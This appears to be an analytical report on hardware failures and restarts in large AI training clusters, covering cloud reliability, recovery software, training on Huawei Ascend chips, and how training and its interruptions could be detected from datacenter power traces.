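For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection restarted the job with all the fixes it had collected. Engineers had adjusted the alarms and the checkpoint frequency and improved the detection of hardware faults. Goodput over these steps was 92.3%. At that rate, the whole run would have finished about two days earlier and saved roughly 280,000 GPU-hours. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) assumes a price of $4 an hour for the same type of GPU. At that price, Reflection's inexperience would have cost about $1.1 million, a noticeable but far from prohibitive expense for a start-up.

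Goodput doesn't account for the slow period after each restart. Beam's training typically took 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before it got back to full speed. On average, the GPUs did 18% of the arithmetic they were theoretically capable of, compared with 21% when training ran steadily. Combined with 77% goodput, this means the cluster did about two-thirds of the work it could have done without stopping.

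### Renting a reliable cluster

Most small developers rent their GPUs, and the quality of rented clusters varies. The research firm SemiAnalysis rates cloud providers using benchmarks and simulated hardware failures. The reliability tests take a few days and need at least four servers. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) acknowledge in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* that tests of about five days can't measure reliability at scale over time. The ratings are therefore better evidence about a provider's monitoring, support and spare machines than about how often its GPUs fail.

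Nanos and colleagues also interviewed more than 140 customers, which adds some evidence from longer use. Some had given clusters back because of problems with drivers, servers, networks or storage. Nanos and colleagues also list charging customers while servers are down among the practices for which a provider loses its rating. They give no numbers for how common these problems are.

Good providers are scarce. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reviewed 77 providers and gave 19 a medal, compared with 37 out of 84 in the previous edition. This edition used stricter standards, so the drop doesn't prove that clouds got worse. CoreWeave and Nebius are in the top tier, followed by Google and Oracle. But according to the same review, providers have no GPUs left to rent, so a small developer may have to accept whichever provider has capacity.

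Using a model of cloud costs, Nanos and colleagues estimate that a job on 4,096 GPUs would have a loss of 6.14% with a highly rated specialist cloud, 10.53% with one of the largest general cloud companies and 20.91% with a lower-rated specialist. They assume that the lower-rated provider's machines fail more often and that failures there take an hour to notice instead of 15 minutes. For jobs on 64 GPUs, the losses are only 0.23% to 0.96%.

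The gap between 6.14% and 10.53% comes from overhead rather than failures. The lower figure includes 0.62% for idle spares, and the higher one includes a 5% slowdown from recovery software. Without these, both jobs lose about 5.5%. Only the job on the lower-rated cloud uses ordinary checkpoint restarts, so better software could probably reduce its 20.91% loss.

### Recovery software, spares and vendors

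Developers can download or buy software that keeps training through failures, but on small clusters it can waste more time than it saves. TorchFT, a free tool from Meta, lets healthy replicas continue when one fails. In early tests, Nanos and colleagues found that it made training more than 10% slower, because it sends traffic between replicas over a slower network. On 1,000 GPUs, restarts add only 4% to training time even if each takes two hours, so a developer with a cluster that size would be better off without TorchFT.

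Amazon's version copies the model's state from other GPUs and cuts recovery from 15 minutes to 1 minute 45 seconds. It works only on Amazon's cloud and uses extra GPU memory, which causes the 5% slowdown in the cost model. At one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, the faster recovery would offset that slowdown only on clusters of about 11,000 GPUs or more. A third product, TorchPass, moves work from a failing server to a spare without slowing training, but it requires a paid license and idle servers.

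Ordinary automatic restarts are cheaper and enough for most small jobs. Kokolis and colleagues describe health checks that run every five minutes on Meta's A100 clusters. If a serious fault stops a job, the scheduler removes the bad server and puts the job back in the queue. Researchers only have to write code that can save its progress and resume. Fewer than 1% of jobs that finished successfully had a failed health check, so false alarms were probably rare.

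Spares are harder to arrange on a small cluster. Experienced cloud companies keep 2 to 6% of their servers in reserve and can share them among many customers, while a developer with its own cluster must pay for all its spares. Lablup had three spares among 63 servers, but staff often used them in place of slow machines, which could leave too few healthy servers for a restart.

Newer hardware makes this worse, because one fault can disable a whole rack. A cluster of about 500 GPUs has seven racks of 72, so losing one removes 14% of its capacity, a much larger share than in a big cluster. Providers told Nanos and colleagues that after a fault in the part that connects the GPUs within a rack, preparing the rack for use again takes from nine hours to several days. The best clouds guarantee that each rack works 99% of the time. At that rate, if outages are independent, all seven racks would be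 working 93% of the time, compared with 53% for a cluster of 64 racks.

Small developers also can't count on help from manufacturers. Coles's coauthors include three engineers from HPE, which built Alps, and one from Nvidia. Nvidia also helped run Lablup's cluster and hosted K2's. A start-up that finds the same driver bug on a few hundred rented GPUs may have to wait for the next release. Published accounts of these bugs still help, because later developers can install the fixed versions from the start.

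### Training on scattered machines

A developer who can't get one large cluster can try to combine several small ones. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers at a time across three continents. Servers could join and leave during the run, so losing one did not end it. Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's loosely coupled training method.

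Training INTELLECT-1 on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3's largest run used more than 600 times as many. INTELLECT-1 is therefore good evidence that training can work on unreliable, scattered machines, but weak evidence that a developer could train a frontier model that way.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work doesn't have to be synchronized. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a campaign on about 10,500 GPUs in which four to five times as many GPUs generated answers as updated the model. Only about 1,600 to 2,100 GPUs were therefore in the part of the job that a single failure could stop. The isolated environments in which the model practiced its tasks ran on more than 20 clusters in four regions. One run lost about 7% of the groups of answers in a batch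 when a fault disabled several racks, a loss Reflection considered acceptable.

### When to build a reliability team

To keep restarts from adding more than 5% to training time, a developer with one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours has to restart within five hours on 500 GPUs, two and a half hours on 1,000, 50 minutes on 3,000 and 15 minutes on 10,000. At Lablup's interruption rate, these limits are about half as long. One person on call can often restart a run within a few hours, but nobody can reliably diagnose faults by hand in under an hour, day and night, for months.

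Staffing costs suggest a similar threshold. At $4 per GPU-hour, 1,000 GPUs cost about $35 million a year. Nanos and colleagues assume in their cost model that an engineer costs $200,000 a year, so one engineer would have to save 0.6% of the cluster's time to break even. A team of five, about the minimum for round-the-clock cover, would have to save 2.9%. The same team would have to save only 0.3% on 10,000 GPUs, but 29% on 100 GPUs, which is far more time than clusters of that size normally lose to failures.

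Up to about 500 GPUs, a developer can usually manage with a good cloud provider, automatic restarts and someone to call. Nanos and colleagues advise designing training code for failures from about 1,000 GPUs, and a dedicated engineer starts to make sense at the same size. By about 3,000 GPUs, the developer needs round-the-clock cover and fault detection adapted to its own jobs. These thresholds depend on the quality of the cluster. Nanos and colleagues assume one interruption per 15,000 GPU-hours for a lower-rated cloud, and at that rate a job on 1,000 GPUs stops as often as one on 3,300 GPUs at Llama 3's rate.

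## Training on Huawei and other Chinese chips

US export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese developers can buy, and push them toward less mature Chinese chips, above all Huawei's Ascend. Developers have trained large models on clusters of up to about 8,000 Ascend chips, and at that size failures are probably a smaller problem than immature software and slow links. Reliability could become a serious constraint on much larger clusters, because a developer needs more of the weaker chips to do the same work. But the published evidence covers only much smaller clusters, and it doesn't separate the effects of reliability from those of chip supply.

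### DeepSeek's failed attempt

The best-known case is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 model in January 2025. Olcott and Wu (2025) report in the Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after R1's release. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems while training its next model, R2, and never managed a successful training run on Ascend, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running a finished model). One person with knowledge of the situation called these problems the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May.

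The account relies on anonymous sources, and neither company responded to the newspaper. The delay may also have had other causes. Another source told the Financial Times that labeling the training data took longer than expected. In June, TechNode (2025) had relayed a report by The Information attributing the delay to a shortage of H20s, the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The explanations are compatible, because a shortage of Nvidia chips would have made Ascend more attractive, and failure on Ascend would have returned DeepSeek to the scarce Nvidia chips.

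The cause of the failure on the Ascend chips is less clear. Olcott and Wu cite industry insiders who say that Chinese chips in general have stability problems, slower connections between chips and worse software than Nvidia's, but they don't report which of these stopped R2. "Stability" is also ambiguous, since either a broken chip or a driver bug can crash a job. Semafor's headline, *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), suggests broken chips, but the article describes a failed training run.

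### Models trained on Ascend

Other developers had already trained large models on Ascend by then. Huawei describes two of its own models in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained by China Telecom's AI institute. Utilization in the table is the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity that went into training the model. For Llama 3, it was about 41%.

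| Model | Developer | Parameters | Ascend chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 135 billion | 8,192 | Over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 718 billion, of which only some process each token | About 6,000 | 30% |
| TeleChat2 | China Telecom | 115 billion | Up to 6,144 listed, in a cluster of about 8,000 | 34–36% |

Training Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter as many as Llama 3's largest run. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (December 2025) described a successor to TeleChat2 that reached a trillion parameters, also trained on Ascend chips.

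DeepSeek's own models have moved to Chinese chips more slowly. The Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had adjusted all the parameters of a DeepSeek model (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from most of its data. Feng (2026) wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but still struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

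DeepSeek may make a second attempt at full training on Huawei's Ascend chips. A Chinese newspaper, citing industry sources, reported that the company plans to train its V5 model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The training would reportedly use the Ascend 950 and take place in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). In December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend, but that code is for inference, not training (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

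Chinese suppliers other than Huawei include Sugon. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes the public debut at a trade fair of Sugon's Dawning 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The debut doesn't show how long a training job can run on the cluster.

### How often Ascend clusters fail

The most useful failure record comes from a customer, the team that trained TeleChat2. Hardware faults, including those in memory and in the optical modules that connect servers, were the main cause of interruptions to training. Wang and colleagues tightened inspections and replacement standards, and report an average of four days between hardware failures and a maximum of 21 days. The longest unbroken stretch of training was 288 hours (12 days), so other problems must also have stopped the job.

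An average of four days between hardware failures on 4,096 to 6,144 chips equals 390,000 to 590,000 chip-hours per failure, compared with at most 77,000 in the Llama 3 run. Ascend chips may break less often, but much of the gap probably comes from which failures were counted. The average seems to cover the later part of the training, after engineers had removed bad parts, and it may exclude faults that didn't stop the job.

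*UB-Mesh* (2025), a Huawei paper on network design, uses the failure rates of individual parts to estimate that a conventional network connecting about 8,000 chips would fail every 13.8 hours. TeleChat2's cluster was similar and used the same general type of network, but it went seven times as long between hardware failures of any kind. Huawei had a reason to be pessimistic about the conventional network, because it was comparing that network with its own design.

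The new design replaces many optical links and switches with direct electrical cables, which raises the estimate to 98.5 hours. If repairs take 75 minutes, the network would be available 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the conventional network. Huawei also has monitoring tools that it expects to cut repairs to 13 minutes. By the same formula, repairs that fast would raise the conventional network's availability to 98.5%, so faster repairs would help almost as much as the new design.

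Huawei has also said that it extended uninterrupted training of trillion-parameter models on its cloud from 2.8 to 40 days and cut recovery time from 60 minutes to 10, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost (Sun, 2024). Without the number of chips, we can't convert the 40 days to chip-hours. The figure is probably a best case, since it is more than three times TeleChat2's longest uninterrupted stretch.

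The network seems to be the weakest part of these clusters. *FlashRecovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures on more than 10,000 Ascend chips. Hardware caused 59.6% of the failures, and 57% of those hardware failures were network problems. That makes network problems about a third of all failures. In the Llama 3 run, network switches and cables caused only 8% of unexpected interruptions. The two sources may define their categories differently, and a larger share of failures doesn't prove that the network fails more often.

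Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Huawei Cloud, also found in *L4* that network faults were the most common hardware problem in 428 failed jobs on a large cloud platform. The platform used both GPUs and Ascend-type chips, and they withheld the exact shares, so their study can't show whether Ascend was less reliable than Nvidia. Engineers had to read logs by hand in 89.9% of cases. That share probably overstates the difficulty of a typical failure, because users reported only the problems they couldn't solve themselves.

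### How fast they restart

With standard software, an Ascend cluster can be slow to recover from a failure. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Huawei, the Chinese AI company iFlytek and a Chinese university, measured restarts of 231 seconds on 1,824 chips and 1,115 seconds on 5,472, almost five times as long for three times as many chips. Detecting the failure took another 30 minutes with the default timer, as it can on Nvidia clusters.

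Their system, FlashRecovery, avoids most of this work:

1. Every server regularly reports its condition to a central controller, which noticed test failures within 4 to 11 seconds.
2. The controller replaces the faulty server, while the others pause and keep their software environment.
3. The chips read a shared list of everything in the cluster, instead of rebuilding the list together. On 18,000 chips, this cut the step from 249 seconds to less than half a second.
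4. The new server copies the model's state from a healthy replica, so the job repeats at most one training step.

In a test on 4,800 chips, Zhang and colleagues deliberately caused faults, and recovery took about two and a half minutes, including time spent repeating work. Recovery from real faults would sometimes take longer because, as they acknowledge, the system may be slow to notice a process that stalls without crashing.

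Customers can use a similar method without building it themselves. Huawei's *Process-Level Online Recovery* documentation describes a feature that repairs some memory and network faults and restores the lost state from a healthy server. Memory and network faults made up 77% of hardware failures in Zhang and colleagues' cluster, though some of them would still require a new part.

### Immature software and slow links

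Software can crash a cluster, and it can also waste computing power while every chip works. Huawei raised chip utilization in training Pangu Ultra MoE from 18.9% to 30.0% by changing how it divided the work and managed memory and communication. The gain was equivalent to having 59% more chips at the original utilization. Huawei reported these figures itself, and its engineers know the chips better than most customers do.

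Software accounted for 40.4% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues classified, compared with 13% for software bugs in the Llama 3 run. But the 40.4% includes wrong settings and jobs that ran out of memory, so it covers users' mistakes as well as flaws in Huawei's software. Ascend jobs can also slow down without failing. *Accelerating Model Training on Ascend Chips*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, presents tools for tracing sporadic changes in speed during long runs.

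The software has improved since DeepSeek's attempt. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's software and hardware ecosystem mature and describes programming tools that DeepSeek adapted for Ascend in September 2026. Its benchmarks were run on a single chip, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a job on thousands of chips would run for months.

Slow links between chips delay every training step, even when nothing fails. *Pangu Ultra MoE* notes that Ascend chips have a lot of computing power relative to how fast they exchange data. Huawei therefore chose a model shape that needs more calculation for each piece of data moved, and scheduled communication to overlap with calculation. TeleChat2's cluster connected its chips at 200 gigabits per second per chip, half the speed of the ByteDance Nvidia cluster that Wan and colleagues describe.

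These links were not a much worse bottleneck when TeleChat2's cluster grew. Utilization was 36.3% on 512 chips and 34.1% on 6,144, after engineers adjusted how they split the model. Both figures are below Llama 3's 41%, but that gap could be due to different models and software just as easily as to slow links. Good software hides slow links, so even detailed utilization figures don't fully separate the effects of software and links.

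### More chips, more failures

Weaker chips make a cluster less reliable even if each chip is as dependable as one of Nvidia's. If k weak chips do the work of one strong chip, a cluster that matches N strong chips needs kN weak ones. With H chip-hours per interruption, the mean time between interruptions is

M = H / (kN)

If k is 3, interruptions come three times as often, and since the training takes the same number of days, the total number of interruptions also triples. Each interruption idles three times as many chips, but each chip does a third of the work, so the computing lost per interruption stays the same and the total loss triples.

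A factor of three is illustrative but plausible. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system uses 384 Ascend 910C chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 GPUs, which is 5.3 times as many chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Huawei says its system has more total computing power, so fewer than 5.3 Ascend chips would match one Nvidia GPU.

The next table assumes 50,000 chip-hours per interruption for both kinds of chip and leaves out repeated work. The results are calculated, not measured.

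| Cluster | Interruptions per day | Time lost with 10-minute restarts | Time lost with 2.5-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 strong chips | 8 | 5% | 1% |
| 49,152 weak chips | 24 | 16% | 4% |
| 100,000 strong chips | 48 | 33% | 8% |
| 300,000 weak chips | 144 | 100% | 25% |

The 100% figure comes from the simplest formula for restart losses, which overstates them near the limit. Less strict formulas give 50 to 63%. Either way, a developer with weak chips would reach the limits of synchronous training at a third of the computing power.

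Faster restarts can cancel this disadvantage. With 2.5-minute restarts, 300,000 weak chips would lose less time than 100,000 strong chips with 10-minute restarts. FlashRecovery has restarted that quickly on 4,800 chips, but whether it could on a cluster 60 times as large is unknown. The larger cluster would also need more switches and cables, so if the network is already the weakest part, interruptions could more than triple.

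### Reliability or chip supply

Chinese companies seem to have the skill to run large clusters. A three-month ByteDance job on 9,600 Nvidia GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022 and a long record in data center engineering, according to the CSIS think-tank study *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But experience with Nvidia chips does not carry over completely to Chinese chips, and DeepSeek's engineers had to learn a different set of tools.

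Hardware failures account for only a modest part of the disadvantage of training on a few thousand Chinese chips. At the failure rate reported for TeleChat2, restarts would take up only about 1% of training time, even if each lasted an hour. At Llama 3's interruption rate, a run on 5,472 Ascend chips using the slow standard recovery would lose about 9%, and a shorter timer would eliminate most of that loss. Huawei gained far more by improving Pangu Ultra MoE's software.

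Chip supply is a tighter limit, at least for DeepSeek. Shan and Patel say the company can't buy the computing power it needs. They also report that only a fraction of Huawei's processor dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sells many weaker versions. Dies that fail factory tests reduce the number of chips available but don't interrupt training runs. Huawei expects mainland China to remain behind in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time.

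At frontier scale, the effects of chip supply and reliability are hard to separate. Less advanced manufacturing produces fewer and weaker chips, and a developer who needs more of them for the same work will have more failures. Measuring exactly how much each problem limits training would require interruption rates from much larger Ascend jobs. DeepSeek's planned V5 run could provide them if the company publishes the number of chips, the interruptions and the restart times. Another delay would not show which problem was responsible, since broken hardware, a software bug or a shortage of chips could each cause one.

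## What failures and restarts look like in a power trace

An outsider may be able to detect a training job's interruptions from the site's power draw, even if the developer doesn't publish them. When a large synchronous job stops, tens of thousands of chips go idle together, and the site's power draw falls by tens of megawatts. A job on 100,000 GPUs should stop 44 to 80 times a day. In tests, researchers can already recognize training from electrical measurements by looking for the regular rhythm of its steps. No published study appears to use failures, restarts or checkpoints as a sign of training, although a slow, ordinary meter should be able to record a stop of several minutes.

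### Why training has a rhythm

In every training step, the chips calculate together and then wait together while they exchange results. A GPU draws close to its maximum power when it calculates and far less when it waits. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts during calculation and 7 megawatts during communication. The swing is this large because the chips are synchronized, so their changes in power draw add up instead of averaging out.

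*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes power readings from a large production job. Most of the variation in power was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or one cycle every 0.3 to 5 seconds.

The rhythm also reaches the power grid. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a year of grid measurements by the electricity company Dominion contained a training cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for a stability problem. Power supplies smooth out only changes quicker than about 50 milliseconds, so a cycle this slow passes through almost unchanged.

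Inference has no shared rhythm of this kind because servers handle different requests at different times. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes inference power draw as irregular from moment to moment, with daily and weekly patterns that follow user activity.

### Recognizing training from its rhythm

The most detailed measurements come from individual GPUs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings per second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

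The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the GPU mostly moves data through its memory and draws a quieter, distinctive current. Every training recording contained at least one complete update. But a step in Meta's large jobs takes about 20 seconds, so at least three-quarters of five-second recordings would not contain a complete update.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) also used readings from the GPUs themselves. Nvidia GPUs provide these nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the paper's classifier recognized training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. In a fleet of 100,000 inference GPUs, that error rate would flag about 3,000 at any time, so a verifier would have to combine readings from many GPUs or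 set a stricter threshold. The method adds almost no computing overhead, but the readings come from the operator's own chips, so a verifier could rely on them only if the hardware prevented the operator from changing them.

Another approach needs no examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of an H200 during permitted work and then flagged anything that looked different. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The recordings have to cover everything the GPU is permitted to do. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. The recordings would probably also have to include ordinary restarts, or an inference server that crashed and reloaded its model could set off the alarm.

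Attaching a probe to each of 100,000 GPUs would be a huge job, while a single meter can cover a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter. Their method works in three steps:

1. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, compared with the median in that range.
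3. It looks for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame and moves only slowly.

The score is

V = (1/n) × max [ΣL(j, kⱼ) − Σ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here n is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency band chosen in frame j, and L is the logarithm of that band's relative strength. The second sum penalizes jumps between bands. A training rhythm scores high because a single slowly moving path can follow it, while random variation has no such path.

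The method detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with the alarm set to go off falsely in 1% of five-minute windows. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%.

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate still means about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from successive windows. That test raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

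These results include no measurements from a real facility. The training simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which based its model on published research because measurements from the newest data centers were not public. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measured traces.

The assumed rhythm may also be too fast for the largest runs. The simulation has 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second, but a 20-second step corresponds to 0.05 hertz, far below the range the method searches. Shorter pauses within each step may still produce a faster rhythm. If they don't, the verifier would have to search lower frequencies, which requires longer frames.

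A rhythm in the power trace does not prove that training is under way, because large batches of inference can repeat in a similar way, and an A100's own power controls produced a swing at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study had quantified false positives for detecting training from power. Researchers have since measured them, but only on single servers and in simulations. Operators can partly conceal training from these methods, but doing so made training substantially slower or less efficient in published tests.

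### The shape of a failure

A failure should differ from the normal fluctuations in power mainly because it lasts longer. Jensen and colleagues write that large clusters can shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, and they list faults and restarts among the causes. In a synchronous job, the power would then stay low until the operator found the fault, replaced the machine and restarted training.

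| Event | Length of the drop | How often on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of results | Under a second to a few seconds | Every step, or several times per step |
| Checkpoint that stops training | Tens of seconds to three minutes | Every 10 to 20 minutes, if the job saves this way |
| Failure and restart | Several minutes | Every 18 to 32 minutes on average |

The checkpoint row combines two sources. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power falling steeply and returning tens of seconds later. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) assumes pauses of 30 seconds to three minutes at 40% of normal power. Many large jobs now stop for only a fraction of a second while they copy their state to memory. Their checkpoints would probably be hard to distinguish from the regular power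 changes between training steps, so restarts are the more reliable sign.

Power would probably return in stages. In a restart described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, loading the checkpoint took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the first completed step, and nearly all the remaining time came after loading. Beam's training also stayed slow for some time after each restart. A verifier might therefore see a deep drop, an uneven rise and then a slower rhythm than before the failure.

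Cooling would make a long stop look different from a brief pause. In Chaudhary and colleagues' model, computing takes 60% of a facility's power and cooling takes 35%, and the cooling equipment responds over one to two minutes. If the power used for computing fell by 80%, the facility's total power would drop by 48% within seconds and then fall further as the cooling slowed down.

In an inference fleet, by contrast, a fault usually affects only the machines that share one copy of the model. Even a fault that disabled a whole rack of 72 GPUs would remove less than 0.1% of the capacity of a 100,000-GPU fleet. Beam's own inference machines could be repaired while the training machines kept running. It would therefore be hard to explain by inference alone why a site repeatedly lost most of its power draw at irregular times and then returned to the same level.

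These drops are long enough for ordinary equipment to record. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that Meta's rack power sensors average their readings over one second and log them every few seconds. That is too slow to capture a rhythm of about one hertz, but a ten-minute stop would produce more than a hundred readings. Electricity companies' scheduling data, which cover intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, would be too coarse to show most stops clearly.

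### How many drops to expect

If every interruption stops the whole job, then

drops per day = 24 × N / H

where N is the number of GPUs and H the GPU-hours per interruption. The next table uses two of Meta's figures for H. The results are calculated, not measured.

| GPUs in the job | Drops per day, H = 54,000 | Drops per day, H = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 8 |
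| 100,000 | 44 | 80 |

At 100,000 GPUs, some of these interruptions would occur before the job had recovered from the previous one, so the two would appear as one longer drop in power. If restarts take ten minutes and only training time counts toward the next failure, the number of separate drops falls to between 34 and 51 a day. Planned stops, which were about a tenth of all stops in the Llama 3 run, would add a few more.

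At 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a job on 1,000 GPUs would have only about one drop every two days, and any given day would have a 62% chance of having none. A verifier would need weeks of data to recognize the pattern. Even on 100,000 GPUs, only 14% to 25% of five-minute windows would contain the start of a drop, while the rhythm is present whenever the job trains. A verifier therefore has to watch longer to identify training from drops than from the rhythm, but can use a much simpler meter.

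Some drops come from grid problems rather than training. In July 2026, a power line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centers unexpectedly disconnected from the grid. The grid operator PJM reports that their demand fell by 2,970 megawatts and then by another 1,099. A verifier could recognize such an event because many sites drop together during a grid disturbance. The chips may also keep running on backup power, so a meter between the backup equipment and the chips would show no drop.

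Power traces from sites with many users are harder to interpret. In Chaudhary and colleagues' model, jobs starting and finishing cause most of the slow variation in a facility's power. When a large job ends and another begins a few minutes later, the trace could look just like a restart. This would rarely happen on a cluster that runs one job for months.

### Why nobody has tested this

The detection studies were too short and too small to include natural failures. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings total about 117 GPU-hours. At one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, the expected number of failures in them is 0.002. Kimpson's data covers 23.4 hours on a single GPU, so it can't show thousands of chips stopping together. The classifiers relied on other features, such as the optimizer update, total energy use and the relationship between power and memory use.

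Kimpson and colleagues simulated whole days of training, but without failures. With ten-minute restarts, a synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs would spend 24 to 36% of its time stopped at the failure rates in the table above. The method would find no rhythm while the job was stopped, so its detection rate per window would be lower on a real job than in the simulation. This would hardly matter over a whole day, and the stops could add evidence.

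Grid researchers have come closer to describing these events, though for a different purpose. Choukse and colleagues mention that checkpointing and failure recovery add to power variation. Chaudhary and colleagues' model includes checkpoints but has no state for a failure or restart. To test the idea properly, researchers would need weeks of power readings from a large job and the operator's record of when it stopped and why.

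### Whether drops reveal the size of a cluster

In principle, a verifier could turn the formula around and estimate the number of GPUs from the number of drops:

N = H × drops per day / 24

If a meter records 48 drops a day, chance alone would change that count by only about 14%, and by less over a longer period. But the verifier doesn't know H. The next table applies failure rates from real clusters and one projection. The figure for *SIGMA* comes from its median of 2.67 hours between failures on just over 1,440 newly introduced accelerators.

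| Assumed failure rate | Chip-hours per interruption | Chips implied by 48 drops a day |
|---|---|---|
| *SIGMA*, new accelerators | 3,800 | 7,700 |
| Meta's RSC-1, worst month | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Meta's Prometheus, after fixes | 54,000 | 108,000 |
| Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs | 83,500 | 167,000 |

The number of drops is a poor guide to a cluster's size. The same 48 drops could come from fewer than 8,000 chips or more than 160,000. Knowing the cluster's past failure rate wouldn't help much, since the monthly rate on RSC-1 alone varied sevenfold within a year.

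The depth of each drop is a much better measure of cluster size than the number of drops. Jensen and colleagues' example gives a drop of 560 watts per GPU, so a fall of 56 megawatts would suggest about 100,000 GPUs of that type. The verifier would still have to know which chips the site uses, but a wrong guess matters less. Ardestani and colleagues' figures put a 150-megawatt site at about 83,000 GB200 GPUs or 108,000 H100s, a difference of 30%. The verifier could then use the number of drops to estimate the cluster's reliability.

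### What weakens the signal in normal operation

Slow machines change the rhythm of the power trace without stopping the job. If one GPU overheats or its network link becomes congested, every other GPU waits longer in each step. These slowdowns can last from seconds to hours, so a detector built for a fixed frequency soon fails to follow the signal. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, such a detector found 98% of runs when the frequency was steady, but only 59% when it drifted by 0.1 hertz and 23% when it drifted by 0.4 hertz. Their own method, which tracks the changing frequency, found every run at both levels of drift.

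Slow GPUs also make failures harder to recognize. Ardestani and colleagues note that limiting the power of one GPU can lower the power draw of the whole job, because the others spend more time waiting. A moderate drop in power may therefore mean that one machine is slow but all are still training.

Fault-tolerant designs change how a failure looks in the trace more. In Meta's test with 12 replicas, the whole job stopped briefly after one replica failed and again when it returned. In between, only that replica was idle. A power trace would probably show two short, deep drops, with power about 8% lower than normal between them. A verifier who counted every deep drop would count this failure twice.

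Loosely coupled training would hide more of the pattern. If eight equal groups of chips train separately, a failure in one lowers total power by at most an eighth. The groups also aren't synchronized, so their power swings partly cancel out. If their timing is independent, the combined swing is about 1/√8, or 35%, of that in a synchronous job of the same total size. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because the machines that generate answers can keep working while the training machines restart.

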